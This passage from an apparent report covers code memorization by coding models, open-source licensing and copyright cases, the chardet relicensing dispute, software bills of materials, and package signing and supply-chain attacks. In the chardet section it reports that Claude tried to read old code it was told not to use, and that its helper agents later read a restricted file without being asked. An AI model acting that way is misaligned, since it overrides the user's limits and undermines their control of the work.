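GitHub made the first well-known estimate in 2021, before Copilot's general release. Albert Ziegler, one of its researchers, searched 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial for long overlaps with the training data and found 473, or about 0.1%. After he set aside repeats, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and other routine material, 41 remained, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. GitHub later estimated that about 1% of suggestions contain a match longer than roughly 150 characters. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

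Common code inflates any count of copied code that relies on similarity. Thousands of programmers have written nearly the same two lines to check whether a folder exists and create it if it doesn't, and a model could write those lines without having memorized any particular file. WizardCoder's output occasionally matched short functions exactly, even though they were not in its training data.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compares two versions of the same model, saved before and after it trained on a particular set of code. If only the later version reproduces a function, the training is the likely reason. For one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo-3-32B produced near-verbatim matches 1.6% of the time, but the earlier version already did so 1.2% of the time. Only 0.5% of the functions matched in the later version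 alone. Across all the models and languages in the study, that share ranged from 0.3 to 1.0%.

Text comparison can also miss reproduced code that has been reworded. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) points out that changing only the spacing is enough to defeat an exact match. To find deeper rewording, Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent run each original function and the model's version on ten inputs and compare the results. They counted a function as reproduced if at least 80% of the results matched and the earlier model failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met these conditions but looked too different for a text comparison to flag. In one case, the model reproduced values the original author had set for particular cities but arranged the code differently. For OLMo-3-32B, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved the same.

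Those functions matter to a company that wants to keep its trading rules secret. An open-source author may have no claim over many of them, since copyright doesn't cover a program's behavior. But copyright can cover a program's structure as well as its exact wording, so renaming the variables in a copied function doesn't remove the duty to follow its license.

Asking the model for original code may not help. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) tested ChatGPT on about 6,900 copyleft Java methods and found that asking for originality made no significant difference. Similarity to the original code exceeded 0.70 for 1.48% of the methods when measured by average similarity, and for 3.35% when measured by highest similarity. Showing ChatGPT the surrounding class sometimes brought its answer closer to the original.

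### A low rate over many completions

If a company accepts 200,000 completions a year and one in 1,000 is a substantial copy, it can expect 200 copies a year. If 6% of them come from copyleft code, as in LiCoEval, 12 could oblige the company to share source code. With Ziegler's stricter figure of one in 11,000, the company would have about 18 copies, perhaps one of them from copyleft code.

A small project that accepts 500 completions can expect only half a copy at the higher rate, but its chance of having at least one is

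1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39%

This assumes that copies occur independently. In practice they probably cluster in popular code, where the original author is less likely to notice or object. The company's main difficulty is finding the 12 among 200,000.

### Filters and reference tools

Copilot can block a suggestion that matches public code, or show it along with the matching repositories and their licenses. Both options compare about 150 characters, including the code around the suggestion, with an index of public code on GitHub. Amazon's coding assistant has a similar reference tracker. Researchers have built tools that work with other models. *CodeGenLink* (2025) searches the web for a likely source, compares its text with the generated code and reports its license.

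An index of GitHub lacks code hosted elsewhere, code its owner has since deleted, and anything newer than the last update, so a wider search can find more matches. OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) describes work by Oscar Goñi, who used the SCANOSS platform to compare model output with a broader collection of open-source code. He concluded that similarity may be more common than earlier studies indicated.

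Small changes can also get a copy past the filter. In 2022 the programmer Tim Davis complained that Copilot had produced large chunks of his LGPL code even though the setting to block public code was on. When a tool finds a match, the repository it names may not be the original. If somebody copied a GPL function into an MIT project, the tool may report the MIT license, and the developer will add the wrong notice.

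When a suggestion matches a long or unusual function, linking to the matching source is more useful than blocking the suggestion, because the developer can read the license and comply with it. If the tool blocks the suggestion, the model may produce a reworded version that goes undetected. Routine code needs neither, because it may match thousands of projects under a dozen licenses without creating a duty to any of them.

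### Doe v. GitHub

The main American case about generated code began in 2022, when several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without attribution or the license.

The plaintiffs relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or license terms. *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2024) reports that the trial judge dismissed the claim in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged identical copies. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. Miller, writing for the court, concluded that Copilot creates a new work that never contained such information,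 rather than removing it from an existing copy.

Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had argued in the case that the law did not create a new right of attribution. The trade group CCIA, which had also supported the defendants, overstated the ruling when it announced that the court had saved AI training. The judges declined to consider the programmers' argument about what happens to their code during training, because the programmers had forfeited it.

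The ruling also leaves open whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, since the programmers' remaining claims did not include ordinary infringement. The appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract either. The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of copying to bring the case. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed copyright management information.

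In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, a missing notice in generated code does not by itself violate the DMCA's ban on removing copyright notices. If the code is a copy, the original author can still sue for infringement, and the license still sets the terms for copying.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model itself contains copies. In November 2025, a Munich court sided with GEMA, a German music rights society, ruling that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. It held OpenAI, not the users who had entered simple prompts, responsible for the lyrics in the output. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. Both were first-instance decisions open to appeal, and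 neither was about code.

### Who owns code that no person wrote?

A generated function that copies nothing can be copyrighted in the United States only if it has a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler had listed no human author, the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

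The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that people who use AI as a tool keep the copyright in their own work, and that they can protect what they write, change or creatively arrange. But it found that prompts alone, with the technology then available, did not give users enough control to count as authors of the output. A developer who asks for "a function that reads exchange rates" and accepts the result probably owns no copyright in it. If the developer then redesigns the function, they own the copyright in the new parts.

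This undermines licensing because a license is permission to do something that the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. No one needs that permission if the code has no copyright owner. A project can put a GPL notice on such code, but a company that copies it into a closed product infringes no copyright, so the project can't use a copyright claim to make the company share its source. An MIT project would also lose its right to attribution. Copyleft loses more, because its central requirement, sharing source code, depends on the threat of an infringement claim.

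Most projects mix human and generated code, and copyright still protects the human-written parts. To enforce a license, though, the owner may have to show which parts those are, and ordinary Git history doesn't record that. A single file under one license notice may contain a function copied from code under someone else's license, a function that nobody owns and a function that the developer owns.

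### The chardet dispute

Questions about both copying and ownership arose in March 2026 over chardet, a Python package that guesses a text's character encoding and gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006, based on code from Mozilla, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. It had always been under the LGPL, but on March 2, chardet's *Changelog* (2026) announced version 7.0.0 as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite." *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) described an extensive argument about whether using a model was a legitimate way to strip copyleft terms from code.

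Blanchard rewrote chardet because the LGPL had kept it out of Python's standard library and because the old design became slower with every language he added. He finished in five days with Claude's help and reports that the new version is 41 times faster.

*Original chardet author disputes maintainers' relicensing claim as LGPL violation*, by robin_reala, quotes Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers "have no such right." He argued that modified LGPL code must remain under the LGPL, and that calling it a rewrite made no difference because the people involved knew the original so well. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team writes a specification from the old code, and a separate team that has never seen that code works only from the specification.

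Blanchard admits this was not a clean room. He had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and Claude had trained on it. When he asked Claude to describe the old design from memory, it got most of the structure right but left out several components and made up some names. He told it not to look at the old code and blocked its attempts to do so on the first day. He later let it read some files he had written almost entirely himself. Its helper agents then read a central file, without his asking, to check how some older options worked. Pilgrim had written 32 of that file's roughly 567 lines. Claude had already written the new detection engine by then.

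Blanchard's main defense is that the new code differs from the old. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names, found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, while most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the one before. Its three matches totaled 47 tokens of routine code. A second tool found more, including a table of related encodings, which Blanchard considers factual. He also points out that Git attributes none of the new version's lines to Pilgrim, but this is weaker evidence because Git attributes all 3,931 lines to Blanchard even though Claude generated the code.

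Text comparisons can miss a reworded copy, so comparing designs matters more. American courts set aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates, then compare what is left. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own score, while the new one passes text through 12 stages that either give an answer or rule out candidates. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer who asked whether the architecture had been copied, accepted that a genuinely new design could make the new license legal.

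Blanchard is defending his own project, but Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, reached a similar view. Willison (2026) quotes Fontana as seeing no basis so far for requiring the new version to be released under the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in it. On the published evidence, Blanchard has the better legal argument, but no court has ruled on this or any other AI-assisted rewrite.

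His critics have a broader worry, which the law may not address: if this is allowed, anyone can have a model describe a copyleft program and then rebuild it under another license. Blanchard calls that concern legitimate, but replies that companies have always been able to pay for such rewrites and that AI has made them cheap enough for individual maintainers. But that expense used to give copyleft some of its force, because complying with the license was usually cheaper than rewriting the program.

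Others objected to Blanchard keeping the name chardet. Someone who installs it with pip without specifying a version now gets an entirely new program. Blanchard wanted users to get the faster version without switching packages, and he thinks many would never have switched.

The rewrite may have no owner either. If Claude wrote nearly all of it from Blanchard's specifications, there may be little copyrighted code for the MIT license to cover. Blanchard later switched to 0BSD, a license with no conditions, not even attribution. He says this avoids the question of whether AI-generated code can be copyrighted.

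### Bans, indemnities and liability

Several projects have banned or restricted generated code because they could not be sure of its origin. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began to presume such code was "tainted" and to require written approval from its core team. In 2025 the emulator project QEMU argued that contributors could not honestly sign off on AI output while its license status was unsettled.

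Projects that accept generated code, including the Linux kernel, generally make the contributor responsible for it. The Apache Software Foundation's guidance allows AI output if any third-party material in it is used with permission, and suggests tools that report matches with existing code. A contributor cannot be certain that a function is original, so any assurance depends on how well they searched for matches. A ban on generated code at least avoids asking contributors for a guarantee they cannot fully give.

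Companies can get some protection from vendors. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output and to cover any damages, provided the customers used the built-in filters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made similar promises to business customers. The terms typically exclude customers who knew they were infringing, and they may not cover output that the customer has changed or combined with other code, as happens in most software. Free plans usually have no such protection. An indemnity also pays only for the legal consequences. If a product contains a copied GPL function, the company still has to comply with the license or replace the function.

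As of early December 2026, no public court ruling appears to have held a user of an AI coding tool liable for copied code. GEMA and the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* sued toolmakers, not users. Users are still at risk because American copyright law can hold people liable for copying they did not know about. But an author would first have to find the copy, which is hard in a closed-source product, and many open-source authors would settle for a corrected notice or removal of the code without going to court.

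## Can a software bill of materials record AI-written code?

When a company learns that a package is malicious or that a library has a flaw, it must first find out which of its products contain that code. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, so the company can search the list instead of inspecting every product. The list can include packages that an AI agent chose, but it normally has no entry for code that the agent wrote, and it doesn't show whether the agent or a developer chose a package.

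### What an SBOM contains

In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organizations updated their advice on what every SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 fields, up from seven in 2021, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who generated it, when, and with which tool. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, license, identifiers, dependencies, file hash and hash algorithm.

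Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the software security nonprofit OWASP. In CycloneDX, the core of an entry for `requests` looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "requests",
  "version": "2.31.0",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/requests@2.31.0"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, or PURL, which combines the type of registry, the package name and the version. SPDX uses different field names but can include the same PURL. Both formats also accept CPE names, which the US national vulnerability database uses to identify products. A scanner compares these identifiers with published advisories.

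A package's name alone does not reliably identify it. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports that different tools gave the same Java package three different names. In dependency confusion, two different packages share a name, as with the shop's private pricing package and an attacker's public one. CISA expects the producer field to help tell such packages apart.

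The formats require much less than CISA recommends. At the top level, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format's name and version, so a file can be valid CycloneDX without listing any components.

### How tools build the list

Most SBOM generators start from the files that package managers use, such as Python's `requirements.txt` or a lockfile. Some also inspect finished software, for example by opening a Java archive to see which libraries are inside. The generator cdxgen can also install the listed packages, then query the package manager for what is now installed.

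An SBOM's contents depend on when the scanning tool runs. If an agent installs a package with pip but does not add it to the project's dependency file, a scan of the source code will miss it. A scan of the finished container, which holds the program and its installed packages, can find it. CISA's new fields therefore include the stage at which the SBOM was generated.

To measure accuracy, Reichmann and colleagues wrote two small packages and added them to test projects in different ways, so they knew what each SBOM should contain. They ran five generators (cdxgen, Syft, Trivy, ORT and Microsoft's sbom-tool) on 45 tests in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C. The generators passed most of the tests in which a package manager handled the dependency. Several generators also listed things that were not dependencies, such as the lockfile or the Rust language itself.

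Syft and Trivy failed every Python test except the one that gave an exact version number, because by default they don't guess a missing version. If the shop's `requirements.txt` lists `requests` without a version, these tools may leave out even this well-known, correctly chosen package. In the Python and Java tests, cdxgen added entries with wrong version numbers.

In 2024, Sheng Yu and colleagues published a larger comparison of four generators and found inconsistent results and missing dependencies in all of them. Lockfiles solve much of this problem. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy can produce identical, complete SBOMs when they have a suitable lockfile. Reichmann and colleagues supplied lockfiles wherever they could, so the generators they tested probably did better than they would on many real projects.

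Lockfiles don't help with copied code. When the researchers copied a package's source file into a project, none of the five generators detected it. Only cdxgen could search source code for dependencies, and only with settings that are off by default. The copied file was a whole file from a known package, which should be easier to identify than a few lines that a model wrote. Copying is fairly common. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry study of 211 million lines of code on GitHub that classified 12.3% of the lines from 2024 as copied and pasted.

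### Three parts of one program

Suppose an agent builds the shop's exchange-rate script from three parts. It uses `requests` to download the rates and installs a package whose name it invented, which an attacker has already registered. It writes the `read_rate` function itself instead of using a library. The shop then generates an SBOM from a complete lockfile.

| Part of the program | Entry in the SBOM | Use after an incident |
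|---|---|---|
| `requests` 2.31.0 | Correct name, version and identifier | Match it with an advisory and update it |
| The squatted package | Correct name, version and identifier | Find every release that includes it, once somebody reports it |
| `read_rate` | Normally none | None, so the shop has to search its source code |

Version 2.31.0 of `requests`, which models often suggest, has a security flaw that the maintainers fixed in 2.32.0. SBOMs were designed for this kind of problem. Within minutes, a scanner can find the old version in every SBOM the company holds, including those from its suppliers. Someone still has to check whether the flaw matters in each product. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the product that contains them.

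The squatted package's entry is just as accurate, because the package exists and the program uses it. The SBOM has no field for why somebody added a component or what they meant to install. The attacker chooses the package's description, author and license, so a generator that copies those details from PyPI will produce an entry that looks complete and ordinary.

This entry becomes useful once someone reports the package as malicious. The company can search for the name and compare SBOMs from successive releases to see when the package first appeared. If PyPI has deleted the package, the hash can confirm whether a surviving copy is the same file. These checks don't show whether a model suggested the name, so investigators would need the agent's session log to find that out.

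An SBOM for a release can also miss an attack on the people who built it. The agent might install the squatted package, find that it doesn't work and remove it an hour later. The finished script doesn't contain the package, so the SBOM correctly omits it. But the attacker's code may already have run on the developer's computer and stolen passwords.

`read_rate` has no entry in the SBOM because it isn't a separate component. CISA describes a company's own components as "independent, trackable units of software," and a six-line function inside a script doesn't fit that description. The SBOM covers the function only as an unnamed part of the shop's program.

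The omission can mislead a buyer. Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM's recipient should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. If the library that `read_rate` replaced turns out to accept `nan`, a buyer who sees that the script doesn't contain the library may wrongly assume that the script doesn't have the flaw.

### Fields that could record authorship

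Both formats can hold more information about `read_rate`. SPDX can describe a snippet, a range of lines within a file, with its own license and copyright details. Since version 3.0, SPDX has also allowed a software agent, instead of a person or an organization, to be named as the originator of a file or snippet. A developer could therefore record that an agent wrote lines 1 to 3 and 5 to 6 of `read_rate`, much as a Git AI note does.

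CycloneDX is less suited to this, since the smallest piece of code it lists as a component is a file. Its author fields are designed for people or organizations and hold names and contact details. A developer could put the information in a free-text note or a custom property, but other companies' tools would not be able to interpret it. CycloneDX maintains a list of reserved property names so that different tools interpret them the same way. The list's AI section covers models, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and prompts, but has no category for code that a model wrote.

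Both formats also have fields for tools, which are easy to misread. CISA recommends including the name of the tool that generated the SBOM, so an SBOM that lists Syft there doesn't show whether the developer used Claude Code or Copilot.

Ordinary SBOM generators are unlikely to record authorship, because the dependency lists and built files they read rarely contain it. A generator would have to read commit labels or an agent's edit logs instead, and it would copy any mistakes in them, such as the credits VS Code wrongly gave Copilot.

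A footnote in CISA's guidance calls copied code "effectively a dependency" and suggests naming it in the bill of materials as if it were the company's own modified copy of the original project. This works well when a developer knows the source, such as when an agent copies a library's files into the project, but it doesn't help when a model reproduces a function from memory and nobody recognizes it.

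The footnote doesn't cover functions that a model rewrites, without copying, to replace a dependency, but the shop could treat them similarly. It might move `read_rate` into a small internal package and note which library it replaces. If the package used the library's own PURL, scanners would raise an alert for every flaw in the library, including those in features that `read_rate` never had. A new name would avoid these false alarms, but scanners would then find no advisories for the package, so somebody would have to read the note when a new advisory for the library came out.

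### AIBOMs describe models, not the code they write

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, lists the parts of an AI system, such as its models and the datasets used to train them. Despite its name, it is not a record of AI-written code. An AIBOM can describe the model behind a customer service chatbot on the shop's website, but it has nothing to describe if an agent writes the exchange-rate script, because the finished script contains no model.

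According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their data because AI is software. But existing SBOM formats had few suitable fields for a dataset or a training run.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers added such fields to SPDX. More than 90 people took part in 82 meetings, considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, although the paper's breakdown of 20 fields for AI models and 18 for datasets adds up to 38. The model fields cover architecture, training, license and known limitations. The dataset fields cover where the data came from, how it was processed and whether it contains sensitive information. The fields became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024.

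*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding signatures to this kind of record. The signatures cover an AI system's datasets, code, settings and trained weights, so that anyone who receives the system can check whether any of them has changed. The code entries are for code that trains or runs a model, and an entry would be the same whether a person or a model wrote that code.

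*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates AIBOMs automatically. The tool collects settings and test results from MLflow, a program that tracks machine learning experiments, and details from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A language model then reads the project's code and documentation to write the descriptive parts. The researchers tried the tool on eight open-source projects and rated 91% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect or good. Fields copied directly from structured data were rated highest, while the language model sometimes made up details. An AIBOM can therefore contain text written by a model, but it has no field for recording whether a model wrote the system's code.

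Some researchers use the term AIBOM more broadly. Radanliev and colleagues propose an "agentic AIBOM" in which software agents monitor a running program and work out which vulnerabilities matter. The agents follow fixed policies and do not learn, and the program doesn't have to contain a model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) comes closer to recording authorship by proposing a CycloneDX extension that would trace "agentic AI contributions" to a computing workflow. A company that asks a supplier for an AIBOM therefore needs to specify which kind it wants.

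### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most important law on SBOMs because it covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must create an SBOM in a common machine-readable format and keep it with the product's technical documentation, but they don't have to publish it. Under the timetable that the EU adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and the main requirements, including the SBOM, apply from December 11, 2027.

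The United States has no equivalent law for software in general, though it requires SBOMs for internet-connected medical devices. CISA's minimum elements are a baseline for buyers to request and producers to follow, and they create no new requirements.

For AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May, written by the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries with the European Commission. It groups its recommended information into seven areas:

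- the SBOM document itself
- the AI system as a whole
- its models
- its datasets
- the hardware and software it runs on
- its security measures
- its performance

| Document | Legal force | What the SBOM should list | Does it ask whether AI wrote the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with the SBOM requirement from December 2027 | At least the top-level dependencies | No |
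| CISA's minimum elements | Voluntary | All components, including indirect dependencies | No |
| G7 guidance on AI | Voluntary | The parts of an AI system, in addition to an ordinary SBOM | No |

The binding law requires fewer levels of dependencies to be listed than the voluntary guidance recommends. A manufacturer whose product uses `requests` could meet the Act's minimum by listing that package alone, while CISA would also want the packages that `requests` needs. A squatted package that an agent adds directly is a top-level dependency, so it belongs in the SBOM under either document, but neither requires anyone to check whether it was the right choice.

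The G7 guidance covers AI-generated material only for synthetic data, meaning data that a computer produced rather than collected, and recommends recording how the data was created. It has no similar entry for generated code. The working group considered adding an entry for how much autonomy an AI system has, partly because of the spread of agents, but decided against it. That entry would have described what a finished system can do rather than how its developers wrote it.

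A manufacturer can therefore comply with all three documents without disclosing that a model wrote any of its code. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is still responsible for the security of the whole product, including code that the SBOM doesn't list.

### Would an authorship field help?

The best argument for adding authorship to SBOMs is that buyers rarely have access to better records. Commit labels and edit logs stay with the project's source code, which a supplier of closed software doesn't share. Suppose researchers discover that one model often writes faulty numeric checks. A hospital with software from 200 suppliers could search their SBOMs for that model and ask the affected suppliers what they have done about it.

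The vulnerability identification system GCVE already recommends a label of this kind for its own records when AI helps to write or classify a vulnerability report. The label shows how far AI was involved, which model the producer used and how people reviewed the result. A producer can also state that AI played no part, whereas a missing commit label could mean either that no AI was used or that nobody recorded its use.

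Software is harder to label as AI-written than a vulnerability report, because a report is a short text from one producer, while a program may have thousands of authors and change every day. CISA recommends a new SBOM for each release, so a supplier would have to update the authorship information each time. That would take little effort for new code if agents recorded their edits automatically. For older code and other people's packages, the supplier would usually have to enter "unknown." A supplier that wrote only a few lines of its product would have to do so for nearly all of its SBOM.

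The other answers would also be hard to verify. A supplier who expects buyers to object to AI-written code has a reason to deny using it, and detectors are too inaccurate to disprove the denial. Experience with the Linux kernel suggests that many contributors would leave the field blank even without commercial pressure. A digital signature on the SBOM would not help, because a signed claim can still be false.

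It is also unclear what the field should record. Labeling the edited `read_rate` "AI-written" hides the one line that a person wrote to fix the flaw, and the label "mixed" would soon apply to most software. Once most new products contain some AI-written code, buyers would learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no field.

Reichmann and colleagues show that even the word "component" has no settled meaning. They define a component as any externally sourced part of a product that can run and so introduce vulnerabilities. A function generated by a model might count as external, since nobody at the company wrote it, or as internal, since it first appeared in the company's own project. If it counted as external, companies that use coding agents would have to list much of their own code.

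Recording authorship could also overload the format. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government meeting on supply chain security in July 2025 warned that putting everything into the new SBOMs for AI "may not be prudent." They were discussing information about AI systems, but the same concern applies to authorship. SBOM generators still miss ordinary dependencies, and fixing that would help defenders more than an extra field that most suppliers can't fill in reliably.

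A mandatory authorship field therefore looks premature. Linking the SBOM to existing records would take less work. CISA allows a component's identifiers to include a commit hash, which identifies a particular state of the source code. If a supplier includes one and also uses Git AI, an investigator with access to the project can use the SBOM to find the exact lines an agent wrote. A closed-source supplier could keep those records private and consult them when a customer asks about a particular model.

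The hospital may find it more useful to ask how a supplier reviews its code than who wrote it. An SBOM could link to a record of that review, including who did it and which version they examined. That record would come closer to answering the shop owner's question about the thirty lines next to `requests`.

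## What do signatures and build attestations prove about AI-written code?

An attestation is a signed statement about how people or machines wrote, reviewed or built a piece of software. The signature lets customers detect later changes, which makes the statement more useful to them than a supplier's record that could be changed unnoticed. The most common kind of attestation identifies the source code and build process behind a package, known as its provenance. It can show that the package came from a particular project, but not who or what wrote the project's code.

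### How a package gets its signature

Package authors used to sign their work with long-lived keys they managed themselves. PyPI (2024) reviewed its old signatures and found many that neither it nor its users could verify. The current system relies instead on the identity of the service that builds the package.

Suppose the shop publishes its exchange-rate script on PyPI and builds the package with GitHub Actions.

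1. The shop's developers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a file that lists the steps of an automated job.
2. When the release workflow runs, GitHub Actions gives it an identity token, a temporary credential that names the repository and the workflow.
3. PyPI compares the token with the registered details and allows the upload. This is called trusted publishing, and it means the shop doesn't need to store a password or permanent token that an attacker could steal.
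4. The workflow also presents its identity to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate for a new signing key.
5. The workflow signs a statement that contains the package file's hash. The signature goes into a public log, which makes later tampering easier to detect.
6. PyPI checks the attestation and publishes it with the package. It rejects attestations that it can't verify.

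Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI can't publish the identity token as proof because the token is a credential. The certificate contains the same identity in a form that anyone can check. Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) says the certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the Git branch or tag.

npm works in much the same way. It introduced attestations in 2023, and since GitHub (2025) launched trusted publishing for npm that July, packages published this way have received them by default.

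SLSA grades the build process behind such a statement. Its Build Track has three levels above zero, SLSA explains:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A record of the build exists | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

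### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them?

Most packages have no build attestation. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest releases on npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries and found attestations for only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

Attestations are much more common among packages that publish regularly. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. On npm, 51.4% of the popular packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones had signed provenance on at least one release. PyPI reported that more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025 and 17% of that year's uploads included an attestation. Limited availability is no longer the main obstacle on npm. Since April 2026, trusted publishing has worked with the build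 services that a large majority of npm publishers use, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026).

An attestation protects users only if somebody checks it. Developers can check npm's records with `npm audit signatures`, as the blog Adventures in Nodeland describes. In November 2025 pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, added an optional setting that refuses to install a release that has weaker evidence than an earlier one. The setting can block a package that an attacker uploads by hand after stealing a maintainer's password.

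Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of them failed because a maintainer had published a genuine security fix by hand. The setting can't protect packages that never had attestations, and in a count of npm malware, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any before the attack. In reconstructions of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, the setting flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. A strict one-day waiting period would have blocked 36 of them without checking signatures.

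### What each statement proves

| Statement | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a file | The file has not changed since the signer signed it | Whether the file was safe to begin with |
| Trusted publishing record | The upload used the identity of a registered workflow | Whether hostile code ran inside that workflow |
| Build provenance | Which repository, commit and workflow the build service recorded | Who or what wrote the code, and whether it works |
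| Source provenance | Which accounts changed the code, and which rules the project enforced | Whether a person wrote or read it |

If an agent writes `read_rate` and the shop releases it, the attestation is just as valid whether or not the function accepts `nan`. SLSA's scope explicitly excludes code quality and organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. SLSA also rates each package separately from its dependencies, so a highly rated script can include a poorly rated package.

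Even the record of origin can be slightly wrong. Some release workflows change the source code, for example by updating the version number, and save a new commit before building the package. Solarin and colleagues found that the attestation may then name the commit that started the workflow instead of the one the package was built from.

Independent rebuilding is a stronger check. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source code and compare the results with the published files. Among the npm packages they could rebuild, 73.2% of those with attestations matched, compared with 52.9% of those without. Most of the difference came from the better build practices of projects that use attestations. Rebuilding the same attested packages with the recorded provenance, rather than without it, raised the overall success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. A successful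 rebuild shows that the package matches its source, but both may contain the same flaw.

### Impostors and invented names

Build provenance works well against packages that impersonate a known one. If a company knows which repository `requests` comes from, it can reject any file under that name that was built from a different repository. An attacker can copy the description and version number but can't normally get an attestation that names the real repository. SLSA therefore describes Level 2 as effective against dependency confusion. The company still has to check that the attestation names the expected repository, because an attacker's package can have a valid attestation for the attacker's own repository. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that npm and PyPI attestations also don't show which registry supplied the file.

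An invented package name has no real repository to check against. Whoever registers the name first can set up a project with a normal release workflow, and the attestation will correctly link the package to that project. pnpm's setting doesn't help either, because the package has no earlier releases. SLSA lists package selection among the threats it does not directly address, though it notes that a link to the source code can support other checks. A reviewer who follows the link may notice that the project is only days old, as the engineer at Softjourn did. But the valid signature could also make the package look safer than it is.

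Provenance can also fail against impostors if it relies on a weak form of identity. Until October 2, 2026, npm's trusted publishing recognized a repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to attack because of this. Bloom also reported blocking a customer's AI agent from installing one of them, though that package was not necessarily malicious.

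### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript tools, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). These versions had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service.

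The attackers exploited the way TanStack built and released its packages, and the attack would have worked whether a person or an AI had written them. They got hostile code into files that separate automated jobs shared. When the real release process used those files, the hostile code ran inside it and published packages under TanStack's identity.

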